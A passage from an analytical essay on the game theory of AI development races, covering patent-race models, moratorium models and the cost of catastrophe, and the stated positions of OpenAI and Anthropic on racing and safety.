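Decisiveness also affects whether secrecy is safer. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only if decisiveness is above 6. At 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher has about a 65% chance of winning. The finding that secrecy is safer therefore applies to races where a small lead tends to decide the winner, such as a race that is nearly over.

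The results also depend on the assumption that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well, the race becomes more dangerous, because part of the benefit of a team's care goes to its rival. With no information and an enmity of 1, a team chooses only half its former safety level if the loser matters as much as the winner. With private information and an enmity below 1, however, weak teams take more care, since their precautions now matter even if they lose. In the four-number model, the danger from a second racer gave each side a reason to stay out. The teams here can't stay out, and the same danger tends to make them less careful instead.

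The model also leaves out time. The teams choose their precautions once and the race ends, so nobody can respond to a warning sign or to a rival's restraint. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft on sharing technology in return for restraint, lists the model among the many that are static and have a known endpoint. Letting rivals catch up can change how a lead affects risk. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard in a moderately hostile rivalry uses a risky technology only if it draws level with the leader, which fits the idea that close races are dangerous. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that earlier work by Stafford and others found that a larger gap increases the risk between bitter enemies.

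## How far the winner takes all

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first team to build AI takes the whole prize, so a loser's payoff depends only on how much it dislikes the other team winning. Economists have studied such contests since the 1970s, usually as patent races. A patent goes to the first inventor, and a firm that finishes a week later may get nothing for years of work. They have shown why rivals for a single prize spend too much, and when a small lead decides the race early. Whether AI offers such a prize is disputed.

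### Why the racers spend too much

Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) describes a simple patent race. Each firm decides at the start how much to spend. This sets x, its chance per year of finishing if nobody has finished yet. The first firm to finish receives a prize, V, and the others receive nothing. Firms discount future profits at a rate r.

If A's rate is x and B's is y, A comes first with probability x/(x + y). Allowing for the wait, A's expected profit is

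xV / (r + x + y) − the cost of x.

Suppose that the prize is worth 100 and the discount rate is 10% a year. A slow programme costs 8 and has a rate of 0.2, so it would take five years on average if it had no rival. A fast one costs 24 and has a rate of 0.6, which shortens the average to 20 months. (These numbers, and the others worked out from them below, are illustrations and don't come from Loury.) A's expected profits are:

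| | B is slow | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is slow | 32.0 | 14.2 |
| A is fast | 42.7 | 22.2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma even though it involves no danger. If A speeds up, it gains 10.7 and B loses 17.8, which A has no reason to count. If both speed up, they spend 48 instead of 16, and the invention arrives after an average of ten months instead of two and a half years. Their chances of winning stay the same, but each loses almost a third of its expected profit.

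Too many firms also enter, because a newcomer compares its share of the prize with its own costs and ignores what it takes from the other firms. *On the Direction of Innovation* finds the same problem in models of patent races. In the example, each fast firm expects 22.2 if there are two of them, 7.6 if there are three, and nothing if there are four.

"Too much" here means more than the firms would choose if they acted together. Customers may be glad to have the invention sooner. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this research, reports that society usually gains more from research than the firms that pay for it do. For most inventions, then, a race may help correct a shortage of research. That defence fails if the extra speed makes the invention dangerous.

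### Later versions of the race

In Loury's model, firms pay all their costs at the start. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) explains that Lee and Wilde changed this in 1980 by having firms pay as they go until somebody wins. The effect of extra rivals then appears to reverse. In Loury's model, each firm spends less as rivals are added, though their combined spending rises. In Lee and Wilde's, each firm spends at a faster rate, although its total bill may still fall because the race ends sooner. An AI developer pays for data centres in advance and for researchers and electricity as it goes. When Vickers combined the two kinds of cost, he found that extra rivals could raise or lower each firm's effort.

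Dasgupta and Stiglitz, also in 1980, assumed that each firm ignores its own effect on when the race ends. With free entry, each firm then works at the efficient scale, but there may be too many firms or too few. Reinganum let firms change their effort during the race and found that they work harder as time passes. Vickers attributed this partly to the odd way her model discounts the costs of research but not the prize. When he discounted both and removed the fixed end date, effort stayed constant and the result matched a case of Lee and Wilde's model.

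In all these models, a firm's chance of success depends on its current spending, not on what it has already learned. A firm that has worked for ten years is no closer to the prize than a newcomer with the same budget. No firm can be ahead, so Vickers says these are not, properly speaking, models of races.

### When a small lead is enough

In the first model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's chance of success rises with the time it has spent on research. A firm could profit if it raced alone, but two firms would both lose money if they kept going to the end. As a result, the firm that starts first, even by a day, faces no competition.

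The argument works backwards from a later point in the race. If both firms continue, the leader will be the first to gain enough experience to make staying in worthwhile whatever its rival does. The follower would still expect a loss then, so it would quit. Because both firms can foresee this, the leader has no reason to give way earlier and the follower has no reason to start. The follower gives up, although it might have won by luck, because it can never become the favourite.

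Two changes to the model keep the follower in the race. Research may have stages, so a firm that is behind can jump ahead by making a preliminary discovery first. Or firms may learn of each other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader reacts.

Fudenberg and colleagues model a race over a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can take no steps, one step or two, without seeing what its rival is doing in that period. Suppose that one step costs 8, two steps cost 18, and the prize is 100. If the firms are level with four steps left, both take two steps per period, and each expects a profit of 14. A firm with no rival would take one step per period and make 68. If a firm falls two steps behind, it drops out, and the leader slows to one step per period.

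When the leader is one step from the end of the race and the follower is two steps away, the follower sprints 20% of the time and otherwise quits. The leader's expected payoff is 82 and the follower's is zero. If both were two steps away, each would expect 32.

A bigger prize makes tied firms sprint for longer. If the prize is 200, they start sprinting ten steps from the finish instead of four. Fudenberg and colleagues add that a bigger prize makes a follower try harder, but their formula implies the reverse for a follower one step behind. In the example, its chance of sprinting falls from 20% to 10%, because the leader guards its lead more carefully.

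Harris and Vickers, whose joint work Vickers summarizes in his thesis, asked how far ahead a firm must be to make its rival give up. They found that a firm that values the prize more, is more patient, or does research more cheaply can scare off a rival that is closer to the finish. They also found that a player that cares only about stopping its rival from winning gains a strategic advantage from that aim.

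When luck matters at every stage, followers tend to ease off without quitting. In Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both increase their efforts if the follower catches up. In one of Vickers's models, which resembles a tug-of-war, both sides ease off once either has a lead. But in simulations by Doraszelski (2003), which Gilbert describes, the leader can ease off and rely on what it already knows, while a firm that is behind spends more to catch up.

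A leader that found a warning sign could slow down without losing the prize if its rival had given up, as Aschenbrenner hopes the United States will be able to do. It could not do so with a rival one step behind. If these models describe AI, the most dangerous time to find a warning sign is when the developers are level and close to the finish.

### The missing accident

In the older literature, a firm can hurt its rivals only by beating them. Fudenberg and Koh say their 2026 model differs because it includes a disaster that strikes both firms.

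A large enough danger changes the game, as in the model of Abraham and colleagues. If a fast programme by either firm in the earlier example exposes both to an expected loss of 15, going fast alone is worth 27.7, less than the 32 from both going slowly. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes an assurance game, in which each firm should go slowly if it is more than about 65% sure that the other will. Any expected loss above 10.7 would also produce an assurance game. The patent-race literature therefore explains how strong the temptation to go fast is, but can't show that it outweighs the danger.

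### Whether AI offers a permanent prize

A small lead in AI could become permanent if it brought the decisive military advantage that Aschenbrenner expects, because a country with that advantage could prevent others from catching up.

The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Experience would then speed up research, as it does in the model where a day's head start is enough to win. Suppose a laggard follows the leader's exact path, six months behind. The leader's systems are twice as capable as the laggard's if capability doubles every six months, but 64 times as capable if automated research cuts the doubling time to one month.

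Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a leader would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. They imagine AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. The racing view seems to assume that being one level ahead can be enough to gain power over everyone else. Domination may instead require a lead of many levels, say level 30 against level 15. If rivals lagged by 4.4 months, the figure for open-weight models in the Mozilla report cited earlier, the leader would have to climb a level about every nine days to be fifteen ahead.

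They give several reasons why such a gap would be hard to open or keep:

- Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so catching up costs less than pushing ahead.
- Well-resourced states can probably steal a finished model. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level means keeping out the most capable states, AI companies are thought to be at level two or three.
- A threatened rival might attack the leader's data centres, as Katzke and Futerman also argue.
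- Military strength depends on large numbers of weapons, and robotics has improved slowly, so a lead in software might take years to become a lead in drones.

Recursive self-improvement could overcome the first obstacle, diminishing returns from computing power, if better algorithms kept the leader accelerating. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply, much as Katzke and Futerman do, that very fast progress makes loss of control more likely, and a country that lost control of its AI systems would not dominate others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't regard any of these arguments as conclusive. Theft is a particularly uncertain protection against dominance, since stolen software is of little use to a country that lacks the computers to run it or the skill to improve it.

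### Whether the market has a single winner

The commercial counterpart to decisive advantage is a *drastic* invention, the economist Kenneth Arrow's term for one whose owner can charge a full monopoly price and still undercut everyone who uses the old technology. Otherwise, competition from the old technology limits what the winner can charge. A frontier model is probably not drastic for most uses if its customers could switch to a free model a few months older. It might be drastic for a task that only the newest model can do, such as running an AI laboratory.

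Patents also give little protection in many industries, according to several studies that Gilbert cites. Secrecy or expensive equipment may protect an inventor better in those industries, and AI developers have some of both. But Gilbert adds that if two firms with the same technology would compete until neither made a profit, nobody would pay to become the second inventor, and the first would have the market to itself without any patent.

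In 2026 Chinese laboratories were still competing some months behind the American leaders, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had driven the other out. If the race were for one indivisible prize that a small lead could secure, the followers should have dropped out. Either they expect second place to be profitable, or they expect a chance to overtake the leaders later, or their governments are supporting them for other reasons. But the lag measures model capability rather than earnings, so a close follower might still have only a small share of the profits.

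Past leapfrogging is also an imperfect guide to the future. Vickers studied firms that run one patent race after another, which resembles the release of successive AI models more closely than a single race does. One firm tended to become increasingly dominant when the firms competed fiercely for customers between races, but the lead changed hands when competition was milder. So a price war between nearly equal AI companies might be a step towards a single winner.

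A leading company's next model would replace its own current one, so the company gains less from the invention than a newcomer would. Gilbert reports that in a model by Reinganum, an established monopolist therefore invests less than its challenger in a drastic invention. But Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that the monopolist might outspend the challenger to keep it out of the market if heavy spending could guarantee victory and the invention weren't drastic. A frontrunner with large profits from existing models could therefore welcome a joint pause but refuse to pause alone.

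### What a shared or temporary prize does to the game

Suppose first that the loser in the patent race gets part of the prize, while the winner still receives 100. With the slow and fast programmes above, and no accident, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until the loser receives about 39% as much as the winner. Between 39% and 60%, the game is chicken. Each firm would rather go slowly if the other goes fast, because the fast firm pays most of the cost of an invention that benefits both. Above 60%, the game is harmony, and both firms go slowly.

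Sharing does not always favour restraint, however. If a pause would forfeit the shared benefits, the game can become the deadlock described earlier.

The same measure applies to a temporary prize. If the winner's advantage is a steady yearly flow that stops when the loser catches up, then at a discount rate of 10%, an advantage that lasts one year is worth 9.5% as much as a permanent one. The table applies this to the model of Abraham and colleagues, with the same payoffs as before (winning is worth 80 more than losing, and racing by either side lowers both sides' payoffs by 10).

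| How long the advantage lasts | Racing gain | Game | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| For ever | 24.0 | prisoner's dilemma | none: always race |
| Ten years | 15.2 | prisoner's dilemma | none: always race |
| Five years | 9.4 | assurance game | 94% |
| One year | 2.3 | assurance game | 23% |
| 4.4 months | 0.9 | assurance game | 9% |

If the leader's advantage lasts only 4.4 months, each country should hold back unless it is at least 91% sure the other will race.

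The table measures how long the *advantage* lasts, which may differ from how long the lead in capability lasts. A country that was ahead for a few months might use that time to disable its rival's weapons, and the benefit would then outlast the lead. Evidence that rivals have always caught up can't rule this out, because no past lead was large enough to be used that way. The disagreement is about whether a future lead could be turned into lasting control before it disappeared.

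Even a moderate chance of a permanent advantage is enough to restore the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a lead will probably bring 4.4 months of advantage but might bring a permanent one. The gain from racing exceeds the loss of 10 from the danger once the chance of a permanent advantage is above about 39%. If that loss were only 5, a chance of about 18% would be enough.

### A false belief in a permanent prize

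Developers act on the prize they expect, so a mistaken belief about it can start a race that the actual prize would not justify. Suppose the winner's advantage would last 4.4 months, but one government is convinced it would last for ever. That government will race whatever its rival does. If the rival knows this, and its own entry would add nothing to the danger, it gains 0.9 by racing rather than holding back. Each then ends up 10 worse off than if both had held back.

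Commercial rivals can make the same mistake. If the two firms in the patent race think the prize is worth 100, both choose the fast programme. If it turns out to be worth 40, each can expect to lose 5.5. If they had known the true value, each would have chosen the slow programme whatever the other did. Enormous spending on AI therefore shows that investors believe in an enormous prize, but it doesn't show that the prize exists or that only one company can have it.

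People may also respond to a winner-take-all contest more strongly than these calculations imply. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews earlier experiments with contests and tournaments. Participants often took greater risks when more of the reward went to the winner, or when they had little chance of winning. A developer that has fallen behind and is convinced that second place is worthless may therefore take risks that the patent-race models do not predict, since in those models a follower with no hope of winning drops out.

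## How likely and how costly a catastrophe must be

Roussel and colleagues try to work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a government preferred to stop racing. Their 2026 preprint defends a moratorium on superintelligence, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. The model has four inputs:

- the *capability gap*, which is how far the frontrunner is ahead
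- the *winner's advantage*, from 0 to 1, which plays the part of enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues (at 1, winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0)
- the *cost of uncontrolled AI*, C, which both sides suffer in a catastrophe
- *technological uncertainty*, described as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all

In the formulas, however, one side always builds superintelligence, so the last input really measures how much luck affects who comes first.

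A side that restrains runs no risk of catastrophe. One that races is faster, but if it comes first there is a 15% chance that it loses control. Suppose the rivals are equal, the winner's advantage is 1 and uncertainty is 0.1. Racing alone then raises a side's chance of coming first from 50% to 82%. The payoffs, calculated from the formulas in the appendix, are:

| | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
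| Both restrain (R) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone (T) | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race (P) | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| It restrains alone (S) | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Game | prisoner's dilemma | assurance game | harmony |

Racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which falls below 0.5 when C is above about 1.6. Comparing S with P gives a second cutoff, at a C of about 8.9. Both sides race when C is below the first cutoff, and each shows restraint whatever the other does when C is above the second. Between the cutoffs they are in an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Trust". The confidence threshold in this range falls quickly, from 79% when C is 2 to 20% when C is 5.

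Both lines fall when there is less to gain from racing. When uncertainty is 0.2, racing alone gives only a 68% chance of coming first, and the lines are at about 0.8 and 2.2. If the winner's advantage is lowered to 0.7 instead, the lines are at about 0.8 and 5.9.

### A pause in which somebody still wins

If both sides "pause" in this model, each still has an even chance of reaching superintelligence, and whoever reaches it does so safely. Pausing here is closer to slower, more careful work than to a halt. Because a side that restrains may still lose to a rival that also restrains, fear of losing can make racing alone attractive, unlike in the four-number model.

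With a winner's advantage of 1, C is the gap in value between a safe defeat and a catastrophe, divided by the gap between victory and a safe defeat. Suppose an official values victory at 1 and catastrophe at −9. If the official values a safe defeat at −1, C is 4 and the game is an assurance game. If the official values it at −4, C is only 1 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the value placed on catastrophe hasn't changed.

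The model also rests on the optimistic assumption that careful work removes all the danger. If careful work left a 5% risk, the first dividing line would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7.

### When one side is ahead

A capability gap gives each side its own pair of dividing lines. With a gap of 0.2 and the other inputs unchanged, the frontrunner comes first 88% of the time if both sides make the same choice. It therefore gains so little from racing that it restrains whenever the laggard does. If the laggard races, the frontrunner still restrains once C is above about 1.4. The laggard restrains alongside the frontrunner only once C reaches about 3.6, and restrains alone only once C reaches about 16.

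Below 1.4, both race. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner holds back and the laggard races, as in the world of "Subversion" mentioned earlier. Racing raises the laggard's chance of coming first from 12% to 38% and creates a risk of catastrophe of about 6%. Above 3.6, both hold back.

The assurance game disappears once the gap reaches about 0.13, because any catastrophe bad enough to make the laggard want a joint pause would then also make the frontrunner hold back alone. Knowing each other's intentions better would not help in the world of Subversion, since the laggard would race even if it trusted the frontrunner completely.

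Stafford and colleagues found that a gap can raise the risk between bitter enemies, but only if the laggard's older technology has a fair chance of winning. They compare the laggard to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner. If the laggard caught up, it might take more care, because it could get the same performance from a technology it understood better.

### What researchers and executives say about the risk

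Roussel and colleagues hold the risk of racing fixed at 15%. The table applies their formulas to other risks, assuming equal rivals and the same gain in speed as before. Between the two percentages in each row, the game is an assurance game.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both race if the risk is below | Each restrains regardless if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 47% |
| 3 | 10% | 30% |
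| 9 | 4% | 15% |
| 99 | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale, and an earlier survey gave a combined 31% chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*.

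Taken at face value, most of these figures rule out a prisoner's dilemma between equals if C is 9 or more. But they estimate the total danger from AI, while the model depends on the danger that racing adds. Someone who expects a 15% chance of catastrophe however slowly the developers go has no reason to slow down.

Executives have mostly been vaguer. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but it gave no probability. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) cites a survey at a 2023 Yale summit in which 42% of chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, an answer consistent with almost any probability.

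One has to go back to the Manhattan Project for an exact figure. The physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped work if the chance of an atomic bomb destroying the earth had been above about three in a million, according to a passage that Polborn quotes from Richard Rhodes's history. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the project went on. If Compton's limit is read as the four-number model's dividing line, W/(W + D), it implies that the catastrophe would be about 330,000 times as bad as the bomb was good.

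Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", since the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. In a later test, a hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the force its designers had calculated. Polborn suggests that 1% might have been a more realistic estimate of the danger in 1942, and AI developers have even less basis for such a calculation.

The game depends on the risk that governments perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this risk is rising. They point to open letters and opinion polls from 2023, the Bletchley summit that November, the national AI safety institutes that followed, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Most of this evidence shows concern rather than a willingness to give up the prize.

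### Safety research that makes rivals bolder

Lowering the risk of a technology can make rivals more willing to use it. Stafford and colleagues studied this in a model of two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better, if it has one. The strongest version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can then deploy it without risk, unless its rival has already ended the race.

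In one example from the 2022 draft by Stafford and colleagues, enmity is a fairly low 0.3 and one state starts a step ahead. If the strongest version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states wait, and if the state that is behind catches up, they use only the weaker version. If the chance is below about 17%, each state immediately deploys the strongest version it has.

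Under the draft's parameters, the whole race has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster when the strongest version carries a 22% risk. If researchers cut that risk to 15%, the race's overall chance of disaster rises to about 16%. Even a cut to 5%, the lowest the example allows, would leave the overall chance slightly higher than before the research.

Safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals may already be using their most dangerous versions. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a partial advance until it greatly reduces the risk. Similarly, a pause in AI development that made the next system somewhat safer, but not safe, could leave both sides readier to race than before. A warning sign that raised the estimated risk from 15% to 22% would make them less ready to race.

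### Who pays for an accident

So far we have assumed that a catastrophe hurts both sides equally, whoever causes it. If an accident instead hurt only the side that caused it, the first dividing line for equal rivals in Roussel and colleagues' model would stay at 1.6, but the second would drop from 8.9 to about 3.2. The first stays the same because a side considering racing alone would suffer from its own accident in either case. The second drops because, when the rival is already racing, staying out protects a side completely if accidents hurt only whoever causes them, but only slightly if they hurt both sides.

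*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the effect of a private cost when the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose, for illustration, that deployment costs 10, has an 80% chance of being safe, and otherwise causes each side a loss of 100. A developer that expects its rival to go ahead will deploy first once the prize is worth 12.5, because it faces the same danger if it waits. The prize would have to exceed 37.5 for the developer to gain after counting its own expected losses, and 62.5 for the two sides together to gain. A penalty of 50, paid only by the developer whose system fails, would raise the prize needed for it to deploy first from 12.5 to 25, and a penalty of 200 would raise it to 62.5.

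Nobody could collect a penalty after an existential catastrophe. In his paper, David Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. He accepts that no developer could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but expects a smaller deposit to deter developers somewhat.

Companies may also leave part of the damage out of their calculations. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced and by 4% if both kept pace with safety research. The model's formulas imply that the firms would prefer the slower pace only if racing carried a risk of disaster above about 6% a year. Customers and neighbours, who would lose more than profits, would presumably want the firms to slow down at a much lower risk. Fudenberg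 and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted those wider losses.

No AI accident has yet come close to the catastrophe in these models, so the evidence about who is harmed comes from other technologies. It suggests that harm to the country taking a risk may not always deter it. Stafford and colleagues cite the more than 15,000 people who died in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, as the armed forces moved rapidly from biplanes to jets. The United States bore most of the harm and carried on. By contrast, when criminals stole cyberweapons that the American government had developed, people around the world were exposed to them. Stafford and colleagues also ran a version of their model in which a disaster harmed only the state that caused it. The results were similar, except that a state no longer had a reason to deploy early to prevent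 its rival's accident.

A firm can also learn from a rival's accident without having one itself. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experiments. That gives a developer a selfish reason to go second, at least if everyone would survive the first accident.

Going second offers a firm no protection if a catastrophe would hit it anyway. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues described earlier, firms in a crowded market race even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author, explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, it "may as well participate". But if one firm could commit convincingly to going slowly, its competitors would slow down too. Giving every firm more resources always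 brings AGI sooner in the model, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the money on safety.

Polborn, another of the authors, had found a year earlier that adding competitors made a race *less* reckless, and that races between two were the most reckless. In that model, safety's only drawback is that it makes a player less competitive, and with more players a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide the winner. In the later model, firms divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous therefore depends on what they must give up for safety.

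### Rivals who disagree about the danger

Suppose two equal rivals both put the cost of a catastrophe at 3, but one thinks racing carries a 15% risk and the other thinks it is 5%. The dividing line in the table is 10%, so the first is in an assurance game and the second in a prisoner's dilemma. If the first knows this, both will race, as in the earlier example of China's leaders and the American president. Anyone trying to change the second side's mind without raising its estimate of the risk would have to convince it that the cost was nearly 7.

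A side that put the risk above 30% would hold back even if its rival raced. It would then have only an 18% chance of coming first, so the side that took the danger less seriously would probably build superintelligence.

In Polborn's 2025 model, even the most frightened player doesn't hold back. Every player's system goes into use, and the riskiest one determines the chance of a catastrophe, so a player who is more careful than the most reckless one weakens their own position without reducing the danger. All the players end up with the same precautions, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine how strict those can be. The players agree about the probabilities and differ in how much they want the prize, but a player who wrongly thought the technology safe should have the same effect as a reckless one. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the careful side does reduce the danger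 somewhat, because the careless side's system never runs if the careful side comes first.

Rivals can also disagree about whose system is dangerous. Tan defines a "saviour premium" as the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by how much safer a developer believes its own system to be than its rival's. In the example above, a developer that thinks its own system is 80% safe and its rival's 60% safe has a premium of 0.2 × 100, or 20. That is twice what deployment costs, so it would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it wants to go first. A warning sign would give it a reason to wait only if the sign appeared in its own system. One in its rival's system would give it another reason to hurry.

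## How much developers prefer their own victory to a rival's

A developer may hurry because it thinks its rival is careless, even if it would gladly let a careful rival win. Others want to win because they want money or prestige, distrust what a rival would do with so much power, or hope to live to see the benefits. Many give several of these reasons. Evidence could settle a disagreement about carelessness, but probably not one about money or systems of government.

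### Four reasons for wanting to win

In the four-number model, enmity grows with the gap between W, the value of winning safely, and L, the value of a rival's safe victory. Profit widens the gap because customers and investors reward the winner. Distrust also widens it by lowering L, since a government that expects a victorious rival to dominate it will dread that rival's success, however well the rival controls its AI.

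Personal stakes don't always widen the gap between W and L. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Someone who wants AI to cure diseases soon could get the cures from a rival too, so this wish raises both W and L. If it adds 0.5 to each in the usual example (W = 1, L = −1, D = 9), the gap is still 2, but the risk at which racing alone stops being attractive rises from 10% to about 14%. At risks below about 5%, the game becomes deadlock, since both sides would rather race than never have the cures. An impatient developer is therefore harder to persuade to pause, whether or not it minds losing. A desire for fame does widen the gap, because the fame would go to the rival if the developer lost.

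The belief that a rival is more careless is a claim about accidents. Let a be the risk of catastrophe if a developer builds superintelligence itself, and b the risk if its rival does. In the developer's eyes, building it is better than leaving it to the rival by

(1 − a)(W − L) + (b − a)(L + D).

The first term comes from enmity and is zero if W equals L. The second comes from the rival's supposed carelessness and is zero if the two risks are equal. For the developers who each put their own risk at 8% and the other's at 30%, the total is 3.6, with about half from each term.

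Suppose that independent tests then convinced both developers that their systems were equally dangerous. The result would depend on whether they were enemies:

| Risks as each developer sees them | No enmity (L = 1) | Enmity (L = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Own 8%, rival's 30% | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma |
| Both 8% | each wants AI built and doesn't mind who builds it | prisoner's dilemma |
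| Both 30% | neither wants AI built | assurance game with a threshold of 26% |

Two developers who don't care who wins can be in a prisoner's dilemma only because each thinks the other is careless. Once they agree that the risks are equal, they have no reason to race. Enemies would still race at a risk of 8%. It may be hard, though, to devise convincing tests of risk for systems that nobody has built yet.

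### OpenAI and the Charter clause

OpenAI began partly out of distrust of Google. In an email made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, told Musk in May 2015 that humanity would almost certainly develop AI and that, if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk that he and his colleague Greg Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could create an AI dictatorship. Sutskever also objected to a company structure that might let Musk become a dictator instead. Private messages are better evidence of motive than press releases, but both sides in the lawsuit had reasons to publish the ones that helped them.

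In its 2018 Charter (reproduced in the policy archive ETO AGORA), OpenAI nevertheless said that if a rival "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

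The clause rules out two of the reasons for wanting to win, because OpenAI would have no cause to distrust a value-aligned project and a safety-conscious one would not be careless. The remaining reasons are profit, prestige and personal stakes, so OpenAI was in effect promising not to race for those alone. However, OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival qualified, and a company that distrusted all its rivals could keep the promise without ever helping one.

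It is unclear whether the promise still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles for OpenAI and does not repeat the promise. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But *Our principles* does not expressly withdraw the Charter, and Not For Private Gain, a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring, lists the promise among the commitments that survived the changes of 2025. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles, not the Charter, as its guide to public policy.

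In his principles, Altman does anticipate periods when OpenAI will have to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. That would be mutual restraint, whereas the Charter clause meant accepting a rival's victory. A company could favour a joint pause and still care very much who won afterwards.

He has also suggested that nobody should win outright. In an April 2026 blog post, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things. His remedy, Euronews reports, was to share the technology so widely that no one has the ring. If OpenAI and its rivals all did this, the difference between winning and losing would shrink, but not by much if OpenAI let others use its models while keeping control of them.

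### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. According to a summary of a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei cited distrust and dishonesty as reasons he left. But the public case for Anthropic relies less on OpenAI's faults than on what a careful company can achieve at the frontier.

Part of that case concerns research. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic believed it could not lead on safety with theory and white papers alone and had to build advanced models. This is a reason to have a frontier model but not to beat rivals, since a company in second place also has a frontier model.

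The rest concerns influence. Amodei hopes for what he calls a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when new employees tell him they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

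Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, put it more bluntly on 29 September 2026: "You can't do safety from second place" (Shapira 2026). Amodei makes a weaker claim. In a reply that Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he says that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier, but he concedes in his November essay that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. He also accepted that Anthropic could have handled Heck's remark better.

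The argument for coming first therefore depends only on how much more influence a developer has in first place than in second. Suppose Anthropic's example would cut a rival's risk from 30% to 22% if Anthropic were second, and to 20% if it were first. Leading would then cut the risk by two more percentage points, but that benefit would disappear if the contest for the lead made the rival careless enough to add two points of risk. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Zvi objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices.

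In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi also criticises Amodei for asserting that others will go ahead regardless. That assertion is hard to reconcile with the race to the top. If Anthropic's example can change how carefully its rivals build AI, it might also have some effect on how fast they build it.

### "We are safer than they are"

Amodei says that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But Anthropic has come close to arguing for that. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* reports that, in a June 2026 post, the company warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if "the least cautious actors" caught up as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had already told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech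 Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026), which quotes him, describes the reasoning as sound and therefore alarming.

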